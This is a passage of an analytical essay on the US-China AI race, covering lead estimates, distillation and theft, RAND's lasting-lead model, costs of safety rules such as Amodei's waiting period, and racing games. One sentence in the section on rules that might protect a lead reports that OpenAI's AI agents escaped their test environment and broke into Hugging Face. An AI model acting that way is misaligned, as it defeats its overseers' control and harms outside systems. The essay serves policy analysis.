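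On harder tests, Kimi K3 fell well short of the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the British and American government AI institutes, reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, the best American models took full control of the target program about 20 times, and Kimi K3 never did. In *On Kimi K3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that the model was about six months behind overall, and at least four months.

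The race looks closer when the lead is measured in percentages. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index reported that the American lead on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two anonymous answers, fell from about 9 percent in January 2024 to about 2 percent in February 2025. People still quote that result, though it concerns models several generations old. The 2026 edition put the lead at 2.7 percent in March 2026 and called the gap "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence estimated the gap at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at about 3 percent.

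Percentage gaps in ratings like Chatbot Arena's mean little because, as in chess ratings, only the difference in points counts. If two models are rated 1,500 and 1,460, people should prefer the stronger one about 56 percent of the time. The ratings are 2.7 percent apart, but adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink that gap to 1.6 percent without bringing the models any closer in ability.

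A lead measured in months is easier to interpret than one measured in index points, but it can mislead when progress speeds up. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, compared the best closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, and the best American ones are closed. They found that open-weight models had lagged by four months, or eight points on Epoch's index, since January 2026. Epoch AI calculated from models since September 2024 that the index usually grows by 14 points a year. At that rate, gaining eight points would take about seven months. The measured lag is shorter partly because the best models gained about nine points between early November 2025 and late April 2026, well above the usual rate. A follower can therefore be fewer months behind than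 before while the difference in ability grows.

David Sacks, President Trump's former chief adviser on AI, said in June 2026 that the United States was six to nine months ahead of China (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). CAISI's estimates at the time were close to his. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Most of the careful estimates for 2026 are between four and nine months.

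Sacks presented the short lead as a reason not to overregulate. A small delay does use up a larger share of a short lead than of a long one. But a short lead is also less valuable, because it is less likely to last long enough to bring decisive power. Supporters of the argument therefore need a reason to expect the lead to grow.

### How a lead leaks away

Followers learn most easily from scientific papers. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and companies everywhere use it. Leading companies now publish much less, but rivals can still see from a successful product what is possible. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, without explaining in detail how it had trained them. Four months later, DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model and published its method.

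Open-weight models can spread AI capabilities more than papers can, because developers can modify a finished model without paying to train it. At present, this mostly helps others catch up with China, including American companies and countries outside the race. It does not directly give China the best American models.

A company can partly catch up with a closed model by distillation, which means sending the model a large number of questions and training its own model to imitate the answers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Distillation costs less than developing the same abilities independently, but it only works on abilities the copier can get the other model to display. If a company blocks requests for help with hacking, a copier will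 collect few good examples of hacking. This might be one reason Kimi K3 did worse on cybersecurity tests than on ordinary coding, although Moonshot may have put less effort into cybersecurity skills.

Theft could close the gap much faster. A trained model is a set of files, and a spy who copied them would have all the model's capabilities. The thief would still need enough chips to run it, and would not necessarily know how to build its successor. Employees who change jobs take that sort of knowledge with them, including which expensive experiments failed. Britain once banned skilled textile workers from emigrating, but in 1789 Samuel Slater left for the United States having memorized the designs of British spinning machines, and he soon helped set up a successful cotton mill there.

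Finally, training gets cheaper even if nobody copies anything in particular. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. In other words, better methods let a developer reach the same ability after a year with a sixth of the computing power. This gives a rough price for being behind. A rival whose methods are eight months old needs

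6^(8/12) ≈ 3.3

times as much computing power as the leader to match the leader's current model.

The calculation makes three doubtful assumptions: that efficiency improves steadily, that the improvements work equally well for small and large projects, and that extra chips can make up for older methods. Some methods only work well at a very large scale, and chips cannot replace missing data or engineers. By the time the rival has trained its model, the leader will probably have a better one.

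It also assumes that the whole eight-month lag is in methods, which the benchmark comparisons do not establish. A rival with the leader's latest methods but only about 30% of its computing power would be just as far behind. Papers, spies and new employees could quickly help a rival that is behind in methods, but not one that is short of chips. China's measured lag behind the United States probably comes from both, since American companies have more of the best chips, partly because of export controls.

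A follower using any of these routes can get close to the leader more easily than it can overtake. Getting close may be enough to keep the leader from gaining a decisive advantage.

### Why a lead could grow this time

AI may now be speeding up AI research. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, used internal Anthropic data in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (published November 2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The estimate covers only one company and the kind of task that is easiest to score,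 so it does not show that all AI research has doubled in speed.

Even so, faster progress would make each month of a lead more valuable. If algorithmic efficiency also grew twice as fast, eight months would bring as much progress as 16 months do now. The rival in the earlier example would then need about 11 times the leader's computing power (6^(16/12)) instead of 3.3 times.

But Chinese researchers can use AI too. If their tools are only six months behind, they may get nearly as much help as the Americans, and both sides would speed up. A lead grows only if the leader gets more help than the follower. That could happen if abilities that greatly speed up research appear suddenly, or if companies keep their best models to themselves.

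Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than those they had released, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Many employees doubted that the companies could release the strongest ones safely. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap compared publicly released models, so it could understate the American lead. Chinese companies may have unreleased models as well. Rivals cannot distil an unreleased model by training their own on its answers, though they might still steal it. But a company that keeps a model internal loses sales that would pay for more chips.

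Computing power could matter more once AI does most of the research. A country with five times the chips could then run five times as many AI researchers. It would probably not make discoveries five times as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work, later ideas are often harder to find, and experiments also need chips. Still, a follower could learn every published method and remain behind because it had fewer chips.

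### RAND's model of a lasting lead

In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Sytsma, an economist at RAND, builds a mathematical model of when such feedback outweighs the forces that let followers catch up. The title refers to a lead that keeps widening until nothing the follower can realistically do will restore the balance. A country could have this purely economic advantage without being able to defeat anyone in a war.

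The model has a leader and a follower, each of which could be a country or a group of countries. It tracks the gap between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely their economies use it, and in hardware such as chips and data centres. Better AI encourages wider use, and wider use provides experience that improves the AI. Both raise income, which pays for more hardware and so allows still wider use. Meanwhile, knowledge spreads to the follower and the gaps tend to fade.

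When there is enough hardware for everyone, two equations describe the main loop after the initial head start has ended:

- yearly change in the quality gap = a × quality gap + β × use gap
- yearly change in the use gap = ρ × quality gap + c × use gap

The numbers a and c are negative if the gaps fade when left alone. β measures how strongly wider use improves the AI, and ρ how strongly a better AI widens its use. Suppose a and c are both −0.2 and each gap starts at 1. If β and ρ are 0.1, each gap changes by −0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1 a year at first, so the lead shrinks. If they are 0.9, the change is −0.2 + 0.9 = +0.7, so the lead grows, even though knowledge leaks to the follower just as fast. In general, when a and c are negative, the lead grows if β × ρ is greater than a × c.

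In the model, a leader can gain lasting dominance through an intelligence explosion, which occurs when *a* is positive, or by building up its lead gradually, mostly by reinvesting income in hardware. A chip shortage can hold the leader back at first, then protect it if it can afford to expand much faster than the follower.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values, giving the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. In half of the runs, investment responded quickly to new opportunities, and in the other half it responded slowly. The table shows the share of runs in which the countries tended back towards equality, and the share in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the remaining runs, the gap was still growing but had not reached that size.

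| Head start | Back towards equality (fast / slow investment) | 100-fold income gap (fast / slow investment) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% / 23.6% | 45.8% / 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% / 22.2% | 52.8% / 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% / 20.0% | 56.6% / 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% / 20.2% | 62.0% / 58.4% |

In total, 2,024 runs reached a 100-fold gap, and 1,942 of them included an intelligence explosion. Reinvestment in hardware drove the gap in 80 of the other 82, and the loop between use and quality drove it in two. The median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one, according to Sytsma's summary, though the fastest explosions took about three years.

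These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not the chances that a real lead will last. Sytsma drew a evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five runs in eight assumed that AI progress reinforces itself. The upper limit comes from estimates of how much automated research could speed up software, combined with guesses about how much of the gain a rival would fail to copy. The values of β and ρ have no historical basis. Sytsma drew them from 0 to 1, which gives their product an average of 0.25, while a × c cannot exceed 0.11 when a is negative. Most of these choices therefore favour a growing lead even without an intelligence explosion. Narrower ranges could produce many more runs that return to equality.

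The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and that its owners never lose control of it. It leaves out allies and other countries. It also keeps the strength of each force the same however large the gap becomes. Sytsma notes that if catching up got easier as the gap grew, the lead might level off at some very large size instead of growing forever.

Sytsma's model can be used to test how the parts of the argument fit together. Lengthening the head start from 3 months to 24 hardly changes how often the countries return to equality, but mainly changes how quickly an already growing gap becomes enormous. If Sytsma is right, a government should worry less about how many months it is ahead and more about whether leads are growing or fading. Cutting a six-month head start to three months lowers the share of 100-fold gaps by six or seven percentage points, which is a real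 loss but not one that decides who wins.

The follower's options also depend on the pathway. In Sytsma's simulations, the follower responded once the leader's income was five times its own, using strong measures to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware. These measures prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 percent of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 percent of those with one. A country that much poorer than the leader might not be able to impose such measures.

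### The advantages of coming second

A follower can avoid the leader's mistakes and wait until training is cheaper. With a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, a company that copies an ability a year later needs about a sixth of the computing power the leader used. It can also learn from the leader which products people want. These second-mover advantages reduce V, the value of coming first instead of second.

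The first jet airliner, Britain's de Havilland Comet, began carrying passengers in 1952. Several broke up in the air, and in 1954 investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue in the cabin. Airlines lost confidence in the aircraft, while other manufacturers learned from the investigation without suffering the same failures. Boeing's 707 entered service in 1958, several years after the Comet, and sold far better.

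Chinese AI companies may already benefit from being second. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost up to 53 percent less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, but 41 percent more on another. Many customers would accept a model that is a few months old if it is cheap and they can run it on their own computers. A country could then gain much of AI's economic value without ever having the best model.

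The advantages of following depend on the leader leaving the follower free to catch up. De Havilland's aircraft could not design better aircraft or stop Boeing from building its own. If the first human-level AI could design better AI or stop rivals from building theirs, waiting to copy it would be a bad plan.

### Why adoption may matter more than invention

In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares several industrial revolutions and argues that countries have usually gained power from technologies like electricity by adopting them widely, whether or not they invented them. In the late 19th century, Germany led the world in chemicals, then one of the most advanced industries, but the United States became the strongest industrial economy. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and standardized parts through many American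 industries. American colleges trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers who could use these methods. A century later, Japan led in consumer electronics and some kinds of computer chip, but the United States used computers more widely across its economy and stayed ahead.

Adoption is slow because businesses have to reorganize around a new technology. Electric power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors did not supply half the power in American factories until around 1920. Owners gained little by replacing one big steam engine with one big motor, but much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. If human-level AI needed even five years of such changes, a lead of eight months would matter little compared with differences in training, investment and management.

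Ding has argued that China is worse at spreading new technology through its economy than at inventing it. Sytsma, by contrast, thinks China's ability to build infrastructure and deploy AI on a large scale could give it an advantage even without the best models. On either view, a government that cares only about having the first human-level system is paying too little attention to what happens afterwards.

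AI could spread faster than electricity did. It reaches users over networks that already exist, and a capable system could help businesses reorganize. Smartphones went from 10 to 50 percent adoption in about four years, and Sytsma uses that figure to estimate how fast AI might spread. Most importantly, an intelligence explosion would not depend on the rest of the economy adopting AI. The laboratory that built the AI would be its first user, and might only need to give it access to computers and let it work on its successor. Ding's history is good evidence against expecting economic dominance from a lead of a few months, but it is weak evidence about a technology that can improve itself before anyone else adopts it.

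## Whether safety rules slow a country down

Premise 4 of the racing argument, that safety rules reduce a country's lead, may be true of only some rules. If the United States is six to nine months ahead of China, a rule that delays American research by half a year could use up most of that lead, while one that delays it by a week would hardly matter.

### What each kind of rule holds up

Roughly in order of the delay they cause, the main kinds of rule are:

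| Rule | What has to wait | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and transparency | Usually nothing | Some staff time |
| Liability for harm | Nothing directly | Depends on how cautious the threat of lawsuits makes a company |
| Testing before release | Sales to the public | Weeks or months of sales, though research can continue |
| Security of model files | Some research, while staff adapt to tighter access | Small for basic measures, large for the strictest |
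| A required wait | Use of the newest model in research | Part of each wait, repeated with every major model |
| A halt to training | New models | Up to the length of the halt |

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly impose reporting duties. The largest developers must publish a safety policy, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government about serious incidents. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten guesses that the tests would cost a company like OpenAI $25 million, compared with at least $25 billion to train a future model. People at AI laboratories told him that staff time and delay would bring the total to about 1 percent of training costs, and he adds another 1 percent for the next round of rules. An American advantage of 10 to 1 in computing power would then shrink to about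 9.8 to 1.

Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with one or two years of progress. If equal percentage changes in computing power are worth equal amounts of time, losing 2 percent of it delays progress by three to six days. That is a small part of any plausible lead, but the estimate treats delay as an expense, and a company cannot always make up a lost month by spending more.

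Testing before release can take much longer. In 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). Abiri reports that the Chinese search company Baidu held back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators in China completed a security assessment. These delays reduce sales, but they don't necessarily stop a laboratory from using the finished model to build the next one.

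Other rules would slow research itself. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) distinguishes between blocking a model's public release, blocking its use inside the company, and blocking the training of later models. It proposes blocking internal use for ten days at first, and perhaps eventually for 90, while letting training continue. If testing one version also delayed work on the next, developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

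A company that is liable for harm caused by its carelessness can still release a model whenever it likes, but it may choose to test the model for longer. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that new safety laws should not weaken this liability, and that obeying them should not protect a company from lawsuits.

### What a company loses and what a country loses

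A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that leaders of American AI companies increasingly thought a slowdown might be necessary, but that any company slowing down alone would lose too much. In July 2026, an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" made a similar point about countries. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the 1,224 AI company employees who had signed it asked the American government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

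If a national law makes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all wait 60 days, none of them loses ground to the others, but all three may lose ground to Chinese companies. On the other hand, a rule that badly hurts one American company may not shrink the US lead if another American company is just as far ahead. A company's complaint that a rule is expensive is therefore weak evidence that the rule threatens the national lead, unless the expense leaves the whole industry with less money for chips and research.

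### Abiri's case against the "Regulation Sacrifice"

Abiri defines the "Regulation Sacrifice" as the view that every month of extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from early oversight. On this view, governments should win the race first and "tidy up later". He says the view depends on three assumptions: that removing rules produces a useful burst of speed, that the burst produces a lasting lead, and that the lead makes a country safer than the rules would have done.

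He disputes the first assumption, noting that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. He attributes this to falling costs and the spread of knowledge. But neither rules out a lasting lead if AI greatly speeds up the leader's research.

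He argues against the third assumption by pointing to the harm that rules prevent (H in the inequality d × V > H). He expects weaker rules to make cyberattacks and misinformation worse soon, then help more people make biological weapons, and finally leave countries with AI systems they cannot control. A rival that copies an unsafe system gets its dangerous abilities too, so winning the race would not remove these dangers.

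The second assumption is closest to premise 4. Abiri calls it the "low drag" assumption, although it is the assumption that rules cause a lot of drag. Much of his evidence against it is weak. For example, he cites IBM's report that common standards for recording where its data came from cut approval time by 58 percent for outside data and 62 percent for its own. But IBM was describing its own programme, and better record-keeping is a much lighter burden than waiting for a government's permission.

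Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which companies test new products under supervision. The regulator authorized companies in the sandbox 40 percent faster than under its normal procedure, and a study that Abiri cites found that these companies raised about 15 percent more money. This is good evidence that a helpful regulator is better than a slow one, but not that regulated companies move faster than unregulated ones. Abiri also presents a survey of institutional investors as early evidence from AI regulation. In that survey, 57 percent named clear rules as the main stimulus for growth, but the survey was about digital assets, a category that includes cryptocurrencies.

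He accepts that badly designed rules can be very expensive. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. In one survey, 90 percent of small banks said their compliance costs had gone up, and many had stopped offering some kinds of loan.

### What studies of other rules have found

The best evidence for the deregulators comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Jia, Jin and Wagman compared investment in young technology companies in Europe and the United States before and after that date. The 2018 version of their paper, *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, estimated that the law reduced the number of European deals by 17.6 percent and the average amount raised per deal by 39.6 percent. That version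 covered only the law's first few months, when some investors may have been waiting to see how it would work.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that GDPR drove out about a third of existing apps and that the number of new ones fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have misused people's data, in which case removing them was partly the purpose of the law, but the drop in new apps is harder to justify that way. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer and colleagues, 2024) found that two years after GDPR took effect, European companies were storing 26 percent less data and doing 15 percent less computing than comparable American ones.

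Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that people wrongly blame digital regulation for Europe's weakness in technology. She accepts that complying is expensive, especially for small companies, but thinks Europe's fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration rules and inflexible labour markets matter far more. Amazon, Google and Facebook were dominant in Europe long before GDPR took effect in 2018, which supports her view. Her argument is compatible with the studies of GDPR, because a law can noticeably reduce investment and still explain little of a gap that was already large.

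In 1995, Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde proposed that well-designed environmental rules could push companies to find improvements worth more than the rules cost. Dechezleprêtre and Sato reviewed the evidence in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017) and found that strict rules slightly harmed trade, employment and productivity, mostly in industries that use a lot of energy. The rules encouraged cleaner technology, but the benefits did not seem large enough to cover the regulated companies' costs. The evidence that rules often cost little is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they pay for themselves.

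Estimates of what AI laws cost vary widely. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology regulation, predicted that the EU's proposed AI Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 percent. It based this partly on a study for the European Commission, which had put the extra cost at up to 17 percent. Researchers who had worked on that study replied that the figure applied only to high-risk systems, such as software for choosing whom to hire, and only to companies that had none of the required procedures in place. The draft law did not yet include special duties for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, so neither estimate is much use for predicting the effects of those duties.

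These findings apply only partly to the race for human-level AI. GDPR was hardest on small companies, while SB 53 applies to the largest developers, which can afford lawyers and testers. Emissions limits lead engineers to develop better technology, such as cleaner engines, whereas safety tests for AI encourage work on safety, which may or may not make the AI more capable.

Most importantly, these studies measure money, jobs or numbers of products, while the racing argument depends on how many months of delay rules cause. Abiri offers American drug regulation as a success because the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after companies began paying fees that let the regulator hire more staff. But if AI developers had to wait even 9.9 months before using each new model in their research, a country could lose a lead of more than nine months.

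### What Amodei's waiting period would cost

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) supported his September call for a slowdown with a three-step plan. Independent evaluators would work inside companies, democratic countries would then coordinate with each other, and finally they would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, and that companies could gain this time by coordinating, without the United States losing its lead.

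In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlines a possible law but still rejects a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The law would include risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a "waiting period". Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) quotes the passage on this period, during which developers could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future models. The wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could later make it much longer. Anthropic is voluntarily adopting a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

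A 60-day wait would use up 22 percent of a nine-month lead (60 of 270 days), and a 90-day wait would use up half of a six-month lead (90 of 180 days). Both figures assume that China does not slow down too.

This calculation treats one wait as a complete stop, but researchers would keep using the best model they were already allowed to use, so each wait would delay progress by less than its full length. However, developers would wait again after every major new model, and the delays would add up. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. It would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months, or between 39 and 83 percent of a lead of six to nine months.

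*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. The 126 days would be 47 to 70 percent of the lead. A 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The two sets of estimates roughly agree, but they share the same assumptions, so neither independently confirms the other. Lifland warns that his figures are very uncertain, and he assumes the wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement in a model.

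Halving a lead need not halve the chance of winning. In Sytsma's simulations, halving a six-month head start lowered the share of runs that ended in a 100-fold income gap by only six or seven percentage points. If the real chance of winning fell by that much and V were 100, waiting would reduce the expected value by 6 or 7, and would be worthwhile if it prevented more expected harm than that.

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump against slowing down. Many of Amodei's other critics think he is asking for too little. Gould and Bostock point out that the wait falls well short of the extra year or two he wanted. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day version hopelessly inadequate. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible while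 seeking a deal with China, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years and the American lead is much shorter than that.

A waiting period is an unusual safety rule because its benefit comes from the delay. Shortening it preserves more of a country's lead but leaves less time for safety work. With a testing rule, by contrast, a government can shorten the delay by hiring more testers, without making the tests less thorough.

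The proposal Lifland quotes also restricts research but not sales. Unless another rule delayed the release, a company could sell its new model immediately, and a Chinese laboratory could start learning from the model's answers before the company's own researchers were allowed to use it. Delaying the release as well would remove this problem, but the company would lose sales.

### Rules that might protect a lead

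Careless development can cause delays too. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its work on new models after its AI agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Parrack argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. Developing models at a steadier pace might therefore take no longer overall.

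Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has a one-in-four chance of an accident that would stop its research for 60 days. A test that reliably prevented this would save 15 days on average, so it would be worth a 14-day delay even to a government that cared only about speed. Parrack's argument is plausible, but it depends on the rule catching problems that the company would otherwise miss, and companies already have good reasons to avoid long stoppages.

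Security rules have a similar justification. Suppose a country has an eight-month lead and a 30 percent chance that spies will steal its best model, which would cut the lead to one month. Its expected lead is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.9 months. If a security rule delays research by a month but reduces the chance of theft to 10 percent, the expected lead rises to 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 1 = 6.4 months. If the rule only reduces the chance to 20 percent, the expected lead falls to 5.8 months, slightly less than without the rule.

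SB 53, which Astral Codex Ten calls the strictest AI security law on the books, requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased models. A reporting requirement does not by itself make developers meet a security standard. Parrack doubts that laboratories are on course to withstand attacks by a foreign state, and thinks slower development would give them time to improve. The strictest security measures could be a serious burden, for instance by preventing researchers from sharing code freely, and they would not stop rivals from copying a public model's answers.

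Slower releases might hinder that kind of copying. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) describes an analysis that compares American developers to a speedboat and Chinese ones to a water-skier, who has to slow down when the boat does. In the same article, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment attributes China's reliance on distillation to its shortage of computing power. *America First* adds that American laboratories could keep their lead by releasing models more slowly without slowing their internal research as much. Its author calls this speculation, and nobody has measured how much of China's progress depends on American models. The water-skier comparison also leaves out China's original research, which could let its laboratories move ahead if American research slowed for long enough.

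Export controls on AI chips fall outside this definition of safety rules because they restrict chip sellers rather than AI developers. They matter here because they could lengthen the American lead, so that a delay for safety would take a smaller share of it. A 60-day delay would use up 22 percent of a nine-month lead but 11 percent of an 18-month one. Testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important of the factors under American control that could let China catch up. Anthropic would also benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips.

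Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if there were no smuggling. With smuggling at its usual rate, the ratio would fall to 10, and with large legal sales of advanced chips it would fall to about 2. He expects safety laws to add 1 or 2 percent to training costs, which is tiny compared with changes of that size. He thinks anyone who opposes such laws because of China should care much more about chips.

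Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Research does not speed up in proportion to computing power, so he estimates that the American laboratory could do research about 1.9 times as fast if the two had equally good AI. At that speed, it could later make up for time lost to caution. But such a difference in speed would suggest that China's lag should have grown steadily since 2023, and the measured lag has not. Chinese laboratories may be recovering much of the difference by copying.

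CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, also expected the gap in AI abilities to widen as export controls took effect. The estimates for 2026 do not yet show this, but smuggling and changes to the controls make it hard to tell what strict controls would have achieved. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national chip totals are the wrong measure, because China could concentrate its chips in one laboratory. According to the paper, China had enough chips to match training runs that used about 100,000 advanced chips, but matching the largest runs would become harder if they needed millions by 2030.

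Export controls are also hard to enforce. American officials can license the sale of a chip, but they have trouble checking what happens to it once it is in China, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) points out. Beijing can also limit imports, or require companies to buy Chinese chips alongside foreign ones, to help its own chip industry grow. If Chinese companies learned to make enough good chips, the United States would lose both the sales and the extra time for caution.

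## When holding back is rational: games between two countries

The estimates of how much of its lead the United States would lose during a waiting period assume that China does not slow down. If China waited too, the American lead would shrink much less. Each government therefore has to guess what the other will do before it can work out whether holding back is wise. Several researchers have modelled this problem as a game, and they reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about how bad an AI catastrophe would be compared with losing the race.

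### The RAND model

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, describe two countries that each choose between a baseline AI programme and an accelerated one, which pays less attention to risk. They choose at the same time, and exactly one of them reaches AGI first. Four numbers determine the payoffs:

- A is the payoff for coming first.
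- B is the payoff for coming second and adopting the technology later.
- x is the chance that a cautious country beats an accelerating one. It is less than 0.5.
- c is the cost to each country if either of them accelerates. It covers dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

Two countries that make the same choice each have an even chance of coming first. If both are cautious, each can expect 0.5A + 0.5B. A country that accelerates against a cautious rival can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtracting one from the other shows what it gains by accelerating:

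(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

A country therefore does better by accelerating against a cautious rival if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. This is the inequality d × V > H with different symbols. A − B is the value of coming first instead of second, 0.5 − x is the chance of winning that a country gives up by being cautious, and c is the harm that caution prevents.

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3. The table shows what a country can expect when the shared cost is 1 and when it is 3.

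| | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates, its rival holds back | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Both countries accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| It holds back, its rival accelerates | 3.4 | 1.4 |

When c is 1, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. Both therefore accelerate and get 5 each, though each would get 6 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that the RAND mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised in 1950.

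When c is 3, a country that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too, because 6 is better than 4.6. If it expects its rival to accelerate, it should accelerate, because 3 is better than 1.4. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria. This is a coordination game known as a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the other. With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game when c exceeds 0.2 × 8 = 1.6.

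Even in the coordination game, a country needs some confidence that its rival will hold back. Accelerating always improves its prospects in the race by 1.6, but causes the shared cost c only if the rival holds back. If t is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when t × c is greater than 1.6. When c is 3, the country must think its rival at least 53 percent likely to hold back. When c is 10, 16 percent is enough, but when c is 1.7, just inside the coordination game, the country needs to be 94 percent sure. Restraint may therefore still be unlikely even when the race is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

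If a country is certain its rival will accelerate, the size of the catastrophe does not affect its choice, because it will suffer c either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a preemption game, in which each side moves early for fear that the other will move first. Waiting does not make the disaster less likely in this game, so even a much worse disaster would give neither side more reason to wait.

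That bleak result depends on the RAND model's assumptions that the shared cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, and that it arises even if the cautious country wins. If instead only an accelerating winner causes the catastrophe, and A, B and x keep the same values, mutual racing is the only equilibrium when c is below about 2.3, and mutual restraint is the only one when c is above about 5.3. A cautious country still has a 30 percent chance of building human-level AI first with a safer system, and if the catastrophe is bad enough, that chance is worth more than a better position in the race.

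Now suppose the harm to each country is 1 if one accelerates and 3 if both do. Accelerating is better against a cautious rival (6.6 versus 6), but holding back is better against an accelerating one (3.4 versus 3). Each country wants the other to hold back. This is the game of chicken, which Abraham and colleagues consider unrealistic for AGI. That follows from their model, in which a second accelerating country adds nothing to the danger, but two careless programmes could easily be more dangerous than one.

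### Why repetition helps less than usual

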